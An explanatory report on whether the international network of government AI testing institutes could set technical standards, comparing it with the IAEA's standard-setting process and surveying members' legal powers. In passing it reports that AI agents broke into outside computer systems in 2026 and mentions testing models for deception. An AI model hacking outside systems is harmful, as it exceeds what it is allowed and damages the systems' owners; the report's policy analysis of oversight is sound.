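# Whether the international network of AI safety institutes could become an expert standard-setting body

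## The network of AI safety institutes and the question of standards

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems, mostly the large general-purpose models that a few companies build, and tell their government what they found. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through such bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The Network publishes non-binding advice on how to test AI models.

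It is unclear whether the network could do more than advise. Specialists at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for civil nuclear energy, write safety standards that many states build into their own nuclear rules. The equivalent for AI would be a body in which government-appointed experts write technical rules that states and companies then adopt. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" are common, but so are objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records two recurring objections in the literature, that the IAEA has itself had trouble with enforcement and that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The trouble with enforcement counts against an AI inspectorate more than against a body that only writes standards. The lack of a shared view is harder to dismiss,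 because experts who disagree about the danger will also disagree about what a test should look for.

### What an institute does

TIME reported that the British and American governments created their institutes to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models. Without that capacity, a ministry has to rely largely on what developers say about their own models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before companies released them.

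The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) gives the example of testing how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The testers first write down the purpose of the test and define the ability they want to measure. They then look through public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring. A benchmark is of little use for comparing strong models if they all score near the top, and it will overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data. Next the testers decide on the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the marking scheme. A model that refuses or misreads a question will score below its real ability, so the testers may reword the prompts over several runs and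 log each change, a process called capability elicitation. Software, often a second language model, marks the answers, and people check a sample of the marks. The result is a percentage, which is hard to interpret without a baseline such as a human score on the same questions.

Almost every one of these steps involves choices. Two competent institutes could put the same questions to the same model, word the prompts differently and report different scores, and an official reading both reports would struggle to decide which to believe. This is the practical case for common rules, and it does not depend on one's view of the larger worries about AI.

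### How the Network came about

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, in which they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories included Germany and Italy but not Kenya. That September, the American secretaries of state and commerce announced that Kenya would take the last place in the new Network, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

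The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Kenya, the only African country. The membership was the same in July 2026. China is not a member. Some members take part through a body called an institute, and others through a government office with similar duties. The European Commission represented the EU at the launch.

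Representatives met again in Vancouver, according to the Australian government, and then in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. In San Diego the members confirmed the network's present name, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a re-focusing on the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The trade news service MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American members had dropped the word from their own names earlier that year.

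In February 2026, the Network's members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, and five open questions, including how flexible a template for test reports should be. In July, the Network met in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning and completed its first best practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will give particular attention to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

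The members do not all describe the Network in the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, houses the American member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits that member alone with founding the Network and promises that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Governments pursue national interests in every international forum, so this openness does not disqualify the Network from setting standards. But other countries adopt a technical text more readily when they believe it is the work of experts than when they suspect it serves a trade position.

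### What the Network claims to be for

In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Its purpose was to "facilitate a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", and so to support "the adoption of interoperable principles and best practices". The members named four areas of work:

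- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems;
- testing, including common best practices and perhaps joint exercises;
- guidance, such as shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

All four carry the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members agreed to act only in line with their existing mandates. The text does not contain the word "standard". The members also did not give themselves any power to adopt a document that would bind one another or a company.

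Six months earlier the language had been slightly stronger. The signatories in Seoul intended to "promote the development and adoption of international standards", and the UK government announced on the same day that nations would align their work on "research, standards and testing". But promoting standards could mean supporting standards that others write, and the members seem to have kept to that interpretation. After the July 2026 meeting, UK AISI described future coordination across institutes, standards bodies and jurisdictions, treating the standards bodies as separate from the Network.

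Since its renaming, the Network has aimed to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating" advanced AI. This brings it closer to setting standards, because a method of measurement that laboratories in many countries recognise is already most of a measurement standard. But it also narrows the Network's subject to testing. A testing standard specifies how to find out whether a model can, for example, help someone write malicious code. A safety standard would also specify how much of that ability is too much, and what the developer must then do. The IAEA's standards are of this more demanding kind. Nothing in the Network's present programme points to thresholds or duties, so if it began setting standards now, it would probably produce test methods.

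Outside writers have been more willing to give the Network a role in setting standards. Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to work towards consensus on some safety practices. It suggested starting with safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, also looks to the Network for common standards and evaluation practices.

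Demand for standards grew sharply in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. On 21 September a group of national leaders called for the control of frontier AI models and asked governments to develop and coordinate common standards. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* lists Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission among the signatories. In October about 400 scientists asked for a new international body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking skills, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the news agency Report. In November Canada, France, four other governments and ten companies signed a declaration that commits them to common technical standards, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety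 and security* notes that nobody yet knows how it will be enforced. The United States signed neither the September call nor the declaration.

Network members are pursuing standards, but largely through other channels. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits two members to work together on interoperable AI security standards and does not mention the Network. Britain coordinates the Network, but in December its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would use the G20 to bring countries together on technical standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. Ministers may prefer political venues for political announcements and expect the institutes to supply the technical content later. Another possibility is that they do not think of the Network as a place to make standards.

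### Three ways of making technical rules

Countries that want common technical rules have broadly three kinds of machinery to choose from.

The most experienced standard-setters are the consensus bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), each country has one member in ISO, which may be a public agency or a private association, and the two organisations run a joint subcommittee on AI. A draft becomes a standard when the interested parties agree on it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) includes experts from industry, academia and government among those parties. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Governments rely heavily on this process. The European Commission has asked two regional bodies of the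 same type, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI, and NIST prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it submits to a standardisation process led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The usual complaint is that the formal processes are slow, and *Beyond the Binary* calls them sluggish compared with the pace of AI.

States create intergovernmental expert bodies by treaty, pay for their staff and give them a mandate to write rules in a technical field. Examples include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which was founded in 1944. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) credits ICAO with replacing a patchwork of national rules and contributing to a steep fall in accident rates. Robert Trager and others have proposed an International AI Organisation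 that would develop standards and monitor compliance, though they leave open whether governments would run it.

A network of regulators does not need a treaty. Agencies that already hold power at home agree on a common text, and each then puts it into force under its own law, as drug regulators have done for decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this idea to the institutes. If they agree on the steps that make up best practice for a given evaluation, and then implement those steps in their domestic regulatory regimes, "that would be a standard". The paper likens the result to IAEA safeguards, but the agency's safety standards are a closer parallel, since safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The argument depends heavily on domestic implementation, because an agreement among institutes is only a shared opinion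 until a regulator makes it a rule.

The Network today looks most like a network of regulators, because its members are public bodies that meet by agreement and one of them coordinates, but most of its members are not regulators. UK AISI, among the most experienced of the institutes, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and relies on the companies' goodwill. The European Commission, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, is the clearest exception. The rest could fairly be described as a network of government testing laboratories.

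*International Agreements on AI Safety* reports an argument that the institutes' expertise would let them write standards faster than the ISO and IEC subcommittee, but that they would seem less legitimate. There is little evidence on speed so far. The network's first best practice document, which deals only with automated tests, came twenty months after the launch and about seven months after the San Diego meeting, when the members turned to measurement. Seven months is respectable, though a non-binding text is also easier to agree on.

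### What a standard-setter needs

Plenty of sound technical advice goes unread. For a body's rules to count as standards in practice, five things have to be in place.

1. Authority to issue. A treaty, a statute or a standing agreement entitles the body to publish rules in its own name, so that a reader knows whose text it is and who answers for it.
2. Evidence to write from. The authors have tested enough systems, closely enough, to know which methods work. In AI this means access to models, often before release, and to the results of other people's tests.
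3. A drafting procedure. Everyone knows who writes the first version, who may comment, how the body settles a disagreement and when it revises the text. Without this an outsider cannot tell a considered rule from the view of whoever held the pen.
4. Members who matter. The states where the leading developers work take part, and so do enough others that the rules do not look like a club's.
5. Users who comply. Developers, evaluators or regulators actually apply the text, because a law cites it, a customer demands it or a competitor already does.

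Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. ISO has an elaborate drafting procedure but depends on legislators and buyers for compliance. A group of regulators can be sure of compliance at home and still produce a poor rule if none of them has examined the product. Authority and procedure are the easiest conditions for the Network to meet, because its members could adopt a charter and drafting rules at one meeting if their governments allowed it. Evidence, membership and compliance depend on others who did not attend the San Francisco meeting, including company executives, legislators and the Chinese government.

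## How the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards

The IAEA has had authority to issue safety standards since it was founded in 1957. Article III.A.6 of its Statute, a treaty opened for signature in October 1956, allows it to "establish or adopt" standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property. It must consult the United Nations bodies concerned. The agency published its first safety standard, on handling radioisotopes, in December 1958, according to its short history of the series.

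Under Article III.A.6, the agency applies the standards to its own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment, services or information it has supplied. It can apply them to other activities only if the states concerned ask. *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Nikolaki, 2025), a set of training slides from the agency's staff, likewise describes the standards as binding on the agency, and on states for operations the agency assists. Otherwise, states may choose whether to adopt them.

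A state that wants the agency's help must accept binding safety obligations. Before approving a project, the agency's Board of Governors considers whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The agency can then send inspectors, and if the state does not correct a fault, the agency can suspend assistance and take back the materials it supplied. It has no such authority over a state that builds reactors with its own money, fuel and engineers. The leading nuclear powers have always built their reactors this way, so the agency has had to persuade them to follow its standards.

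### Principles, requirements and guides

The agency arranges its standards in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals, a single document published in 2006, sets out one safety objective and ten principles. Fourteen volumes of Safety Requirements, seven general and seven for particular kinds of facility or activity, turn the principles into obligations, expressed with the word "shall". Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, using the word "should". Nikolaki counted 133 published standards in March 2025, nearly all of them guides.

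"Shall" and "should" differ less in the agency's standards than the words suggest. According to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a guide reflects agreement that users need to take the recommended measures or equivalent ones. A plant operator may therefore choose an equivalent method, but it may not do nothing. The standards do not generally bind states, so even "shall" creates a legal duty only where a statute, a regulator or an agreement with the agency has adopted the text.

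The agency's rules on regulators show how the tiers fit together. One of the ten principles calls for an effective legal framework for safety, including an independent regulatory body. A volume of Safety Requirements sets out the governmental, legal and regulatory framework that a country must have. Below it, a Safety Guide gives advice on how to organise, manage and staff the regulator. Readers can trace each of the guide's recommendations to a requirement, and then to a principle that governments have already accepted.

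The Network's first best practice document corresponds roughly to an IAEA Safety Guide, but there are no tiers above it because the members have not agreed to require anyone to run a test.

### From outline to publication

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work into fourteen steps. A technical officer on the agency's staff first writes an outline, called a document preparation profile, which explains why the new standard is needed. Before drafting begins, the outline has to pass an internal committee, then one or more review committees, then the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees the whole series. Five of the review committees deal with safety, covering nuclear installations, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, and a sixth deals with nuclear security. Their members are mostly experts and officials nominated by governments.

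Agency staff write the draft with experts from regulators, industry and other interested organisations. The committees review it and send it to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. Staff record in a table how they dealt with each comment. If comments from a government and an observer organisation conflict, the government's take precedence. The committees then check that staff handled the comments properly, and the Commission endorses the text. The Board of Governors gives final approval to Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General approves Guides. A refusal at almost any review sends the document back or ends the project.

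The manual gives a minimum time for each step:

| Stage | Who reviews or decides | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Internal committee, review committees, Commission | 7 months |
| Drafting | Staff and outside experts | 2 to 12 months |
| First review of the draft | Internal committee, review committees | 4 months |
| Comments from states and revision | Member states, then staff | 6 to 8 months |
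| Second review | Internal committee, review committees | 4 months |
| Editing and endorsement | Commission | 4 months |
| Approval of Fundamentals and Requirements | Board of Governors | 3.5 months |
| Publication | Staff | 1 month |

These minimums add up to between 2.6 and 3.6 years, or three and a half months less for a Safety Guide, which does not go to the Board. Actual times are longer. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, an account of a Commission meeting in 2014, gives "up to five years" from proposal to endorsement. On that schedule, an AI standard begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 might not be endorsed until late 2027.

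*The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide for Design of Instrumentation* (Johnson and Duchac, 2017) describes a guide that took the agency even longer. It replaced two guides on the instruments, electronics and software that control a nuclear plant. After work started in 2009, about fifteen experts from seven countries, including Russia and the United States, formed the core drafting team. Staff sent the draft directly to more than a hundred specialists and received over 1,100 comments. Thirty experts spent a week in Lyon in December 2011 settling most of them.

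In November 2012 the committee on nuclear safety rejected the draft. Its members disagreed on how to determine the reliability of digital systems, how to assess weaknesses that could disable several safety systems at once, and when a plant needs a backup system of a different design. The following February the drafters compromised by moving all three topics into an annex that provides information but makes no recommendations. Member states then sent 386 comments, of which the agency accepted 159, and some of these set off a new argument among three influential committee members. The Commission endorsed the guide in November 2014, but the agency delayed publication until May 2016 while it revised its higher-level requirements after the Fukushima accident.

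This case is closer to AI than most nuclear examples, because the disputed topics concerned digital systems. The IAEA had a treaty, permanent staff and half a century of practice, but it could not get agreement on how to determine the reliability of control systems far simpler than a large language model. It published anyway and left the disagreement visible. The Network did something similar when it published its open questions alongside its points of agreement. A body can therefore issue a standard even when experts disagree, although the standard may not address the point that matters most.

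### Why the process stays slow

Some of the delay is deliberate. The IAEA's long-term plan (IAEA, 2025), which the Commission approved that May, calls for stability in the series because states may write parts of it into their own regulations. If the agency changed its requirements every year, national regulators would have to keep amending their rules or let them diverge from the agency's. An AI body whose texts gained legal weight would face the same problem, in a field where tests go out of date quickly. The Commission also wants a faster process, and the plan calls for a review of how long each step takes.

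The agency copes with new technology partly by leaving the detail to other standards organizations. Its guide on software was nine years old when work on a replacement began. By then, the IEC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, had published standards on many of the same topics and were adding more. Johnson and Duchac explain that the agency would have struggled to revise its guide as quickly as they were adding standards. It therefore limited the new guide to basic recommendations that would not change much, and added an annex listing the relevant IEC and IEEE standards for each section.

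Governments agree on what a safe plant must achieve, and engineers in the consensus bodies work out how to build and test the parts. Under the same arrangement in AI, an intergovernmental body would handle questions whose answers change slowly, such as what an evaluation must establish before anyone relies on it, and would leave test protocols to groups that can revise them every few months. The Network has so far worked on test methods, which go out of date fastest.

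### How voluntary standards gained weight

The standards have taken effect mostly through national regulators. Many states adopt, adapt or cite them in their regulations, according to the IAEA's account of the 2014 meeting, and others use them as a benchmark when they write or review their own rules. Britain is one of the latter. When ONR last revised its safety assessment principles, the criteria its inspectors apply to nuclear sites, it compared them with the agency's standards.

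The agency has never been the only source of nuclear safety rules. Johnson and Duchac note that most countries base theirs either on the agency's requirements or on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency's drafters try not to contradict national requirements without good reason, because member states would otherwise refuse to endorse the text. This limits how far a consensus standard can go beyond what the main states already do. A powerful member can keep its own rules, take part in the international work and make sure the two do not conflict. This suggests that an AI body might also struggle to impose stricter rules on the leading countries.

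Treaties came later and adopted only the highest tier of the standards, the fundamental principles. The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996, almost 38 years after the agency's first safety standard. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* describes its benchmarks as largely based on the agency's fundamental principles. The preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), commits governments to the application of fundamental principles "rather than of detailed safety standards", and refers to international guidelines as a source of up-to-date advice. The IAEA's brochure *Convention on Nuclear Safety* lists 98 parties as of December 2025 and calls the treaty an "incentive" convention. Each party reports on what it has done, and the other parties review the report but have no power to punish.

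The European Union went further and adopted a directive on nuclear safety in 2009. The IAEA announced that the directive gave "binding legal force" to its Fundamental Safety Principles. When the European Union amended the directive in 2014, it said only that the 2009 text "reflects" the convention and the Safety Fundamentals. On either description, the ten principles entered European law without the hundred or so guides. The guides had some indirect influence. ONR reports that regulators used the agency's standards to derive the reference levels of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), and the European Union (2009) acknowledged those levels in the directive's preamble.

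Peer review also gives the standards weight in countries that have not copied them into law. The agency organises missions in which experts examine, for example, a country's nuclear regulator or its emergency planning. The standards bind the agency in its own activities, which Johnson and Duchac say include safety reviews, so a mission has to judge what it finds against the standards. A critical report carries no penalty, but the regulator can cite it in arguments with its own finance ministry. The agency also uses feedback from the missions to decide which standards need revision.

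These routes took decades and required somebody in each country with the power to act on the text, but the agency did not have to command anyone.

### Safety standards and safeguards

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" often conflate two jobs that the agency's Statute covers in separate paragraphs. Article III.A.6 covers safety standards, which help honest operators avoid accidents. Article III.A.5 covers safeguards, which exist because a government might cheat. The agency uses them to check that nobody uses nuclear material or equipment under its supervision for a military purpose.

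The IAEA has stronger powers to enforce safeguards than safety standards. Under Article XII of its statute, safeguards inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and to the people who handle it. They report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency has no similar powers to enforce its safety standards at an ordinary power plant, which the national regulator inspects. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did not change this. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, points out that the convention has no provisions on verification.

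The confusion has some basis in the treaty. In projects that the agency supports, the same inspectors check for military use and for compliance with health and safety measures. But most of the world's reactors operate outside these projects.

Whether a proposal for AI calls for safeguards or safety standards determines what kind of body it needs. A safeguards agency would have to find out whether a developer was secretly training a forbidden model or hiding computing power, and states would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres. A standards body would need agreement on how to test a model and perhaps on how to contain it. The scientists who called for containment standards in October 2026 were asking first for a standards body, although somebody would still have to check that companies complied. A network of government testers could plausibly write such standards, but it would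 need a new treaty to police them abroad.

### How far the comparison holds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* bases its case for the comparison on domestic adoption of standards. The history of the nuclear standards supports this argument, since national regulators did more than any treaty to put them into effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* objects that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers. There is also a technical problem, because the agency's safety standards deal with a single hazard, ionising radiation, which instruments can measure in agreed units, whereas an AI evaluator may test whether models assist with biological weapons and whether they deceive, and no common unit covers both.

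The agency also had institutional advantages over the Network. Its Statute gives it a staff and a budget funded by its members. The staff may not take instructions from any outside source, including their own governments, and must protect industrial secrets. The Network has a coordinating member and experts who answer to their national ministries. NIST can promise to advocate for American interests there, which an IAEA official could not do at the agency. A permanent staff also keeps the agency's 133 documents consistent with one another, tedious work that volunteers from ten governments and the European Commission would find hard to sustain.

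The agency and the Network differ more sharply in membership. The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the commission that prepared the agency's first meetings, and the agency's Statute reserves Board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology. The two countries worked together on safety despite the Cold War, perhaps because neither gained from the other's accidents. The Network does not include China, so any rules it wrote now would come from only one side of the rivalry between the United States and China.

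The agency writes its standards mainly for national regulators, who can refuse to license a plant that falls short of them. Most of the Network's members do not regulate AI, and in many countries no other body licenses advanced models either. Under the nuclear principles, every state should establish an independent regulator, which suggests that the agency did not assume every state had one. An AI body might likewise have to recommend that states create the authorities that would apply its standards.

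The 2025 long-term plan requires "a certain level of maturity" in a subject before the agency starts a Safety Guide on it. Where knowledge or experience is too limited, the plan recommends another type of publication, such as a Safety Report, which informs readers but is not a standard. Much of AI evaluation would not meet this requirement today. A cautious reader could conclude that the Network should publish reports rather than standards for some years.

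The agency developed its hierarchy of principles, requirements and guides over decades. It issued its first standard about a year after it was founded, on the narrow, practical subject of handling radioisotopes. It adopted a uniform procedure for all standards only after 1996, and a single set of ten principles only in 2006. An AI body would not need a full hierarchy at the start either. It could begin with the few test methods that evaluators understand well, provided that it stated plainly which questions it had left out.

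The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, in which national regulators share their knowledge of new reactor designs, resembles the Network more closely than the IAEA does. One of its working groups documents common positions on digital safety systems. IAEA staff took part in that group while they were preparing the guide on instrumentation and control, and tried to keep the guide consistent with the group's positions. The regulators thus influenced an international standard without issuing it themselves. The Network could play the same role in AI, but there is no intergovernmental agency for AI safety standards, and the nearest recipients for its work are the consensus bodies and the members' own governments.

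## What the law lets each institute do

Like the IAEA's safety standards, a common text from the Network would gain force mainly through national authorities, so its effect would depend heavily on what each member's law allows. Every institute may publish advice, since a government office or a university needs no special law to do so. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can also demand information from a developer, test a model without the developer's consent and impose a fine. The ministry above South Korea's institute has weaker powers of this kind. The other institutes have to ask developers for information and for permission to test their models.

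The table covers every member except the United States, whose centre also relies mainly on voluntary agreements.

| Member | Institute and host | Legal basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, inside the European Commission | Commission decision of 2024; AI Act | Commission can demand information, test models, require changes and fine |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, Cabinet Office | Government decision | None |
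| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research laboratory | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate and fine |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a public technology agency | Government decision | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, federal industry department | Government decision | None |
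| France | INESIA, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, federal industry department | Government decision | None |
| Kenya | Government officials; no testing institute when it joined in 2024 | No statute on testing | None |

Britain spends far more than the other countries that have published a budget. Its AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, which is less than a tenth of Britain's annual funding, and Australia announced about A$30 million. An institute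 with little money tests fewer models and has less experience to bring to a shared text, whatever its legal position.

### The European Union's AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 as part of its own digital department, so the office's powers are the Commission's powers. They come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act gives the Commission exclusive authority over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and the Commission leaves the work to the office. These providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

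Enforcement normally starts with Article 91, under which the Commission can ask a provider for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must then give the testers access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can also ask for the source code and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

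Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

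Article 92 requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. In that act, the Commission could refer to test methods the Network had agreed on, without asking the European Parliament to amend the law. The Commission also oversees a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show compliance.

The office has no authority over national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by any single country's exposure. A government worried about an attack on its power grid therefore has a reason to keep its own testers, as France does and Germany intends to.

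### The British institute

UK AISI is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament establishes it or fixes its purpose. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records that the Prime Minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Being near the centre of power probably helps the institute get a hearing, but a later prime minister could change its purpose or close it as easily as this one moved it.

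In April 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on AI risks and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That role does not include the power to demand a model from a company or delay a release.

The present arrangement was supposed to be temporary. After the King's Speech of 2024, the UK government told Parliament that it would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies" building the most powerful systems and strengthen the institute's role. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports a promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. By July 2025 the commitment had weakened. When asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, a minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point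 of use, and did not mention the institute. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 reopened the question. In August Narayan said that the government would consider a law requiring tests before release if circumstances called for it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced plans to strengthen a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

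In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs recommended a separate regulator instead of giving those powers to UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

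If Parliament passed such a bill, Britain would have an authority that could make a Network test method mandatory. No such authority exists yet, and a committee's recommendation does not oblige the government to create one.

UK AISI works on standards despite having no statutory basis. At the end of November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. An institute without legal powers can still draft a standard if its government wants one.

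### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute, whose tasks include research on evaluation methods, standardisation work and international cooperation. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.

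Power over companies stays with the ministry. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the minister, who specifies by public notice how to do this. The minister can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is too small to matter much to a large developer. Still, the institute could recommend a test method agreed in the Network, and the minister could make it mandatory by public notice without going back to the legislature.

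Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute coordinates several ministries' work on AI safety. It has published non-binding guides on what to evaluate in an AI system and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on companies to cooperate and contains no penalties, so a Japanese ministry that wanted to use a Network text would have fewer legal provisions through which to apply it than its Korean counterpart.

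### Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya

Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in 2024. University staff can advise the government, but they cannot speak for it. Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and funds much of its research through outside bodies. A Canadian bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

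France founded INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025 without giving it a separate legal personality. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. Australia followed the voluntary British model, according to ITPro. Kenya had no testing institute of its own when it joined the Network through government officials.

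None of this has stopped the smaller institutes from publishing advice. UK AISI reports that, around the time of the Network's July 2026 meeting, the Singaporean institute published advice on testing complete AI systems, the Canadian institute on what evaluators should disclose, and INESIA on what to test first when time and computing power are short.

### Germany's planned institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI Safety and Security Institute, more than two years after the country endorsed the Seoul statement. On 31 August the government announced that the institute would start in Berlin. For now it is a "virtual" body that draws on staff at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle and colleagues note that joint statements with Britain and France suggest it will join the international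 network. It would then be a member alongside the EU's AI Office, as INESIA already is.

The government has said that the institute will not regulate, but has been less clear about what it will study. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced a broader second phase. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, urges the government to avoid duplicating the work of the BSI and the Network Agency. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) contrasts Bitkom's preference for a narrow focus on national security with the view of researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who see a remit extending to privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing.

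This dispute matters to the Network because the two versions of the institute would want to work on different subjects. A laboratory for frontier threats would fit easily into the Network's current work on testing capabilities. An institute that also examined hiring software would want common methods for measuring discrimination, which need different data and expertise.

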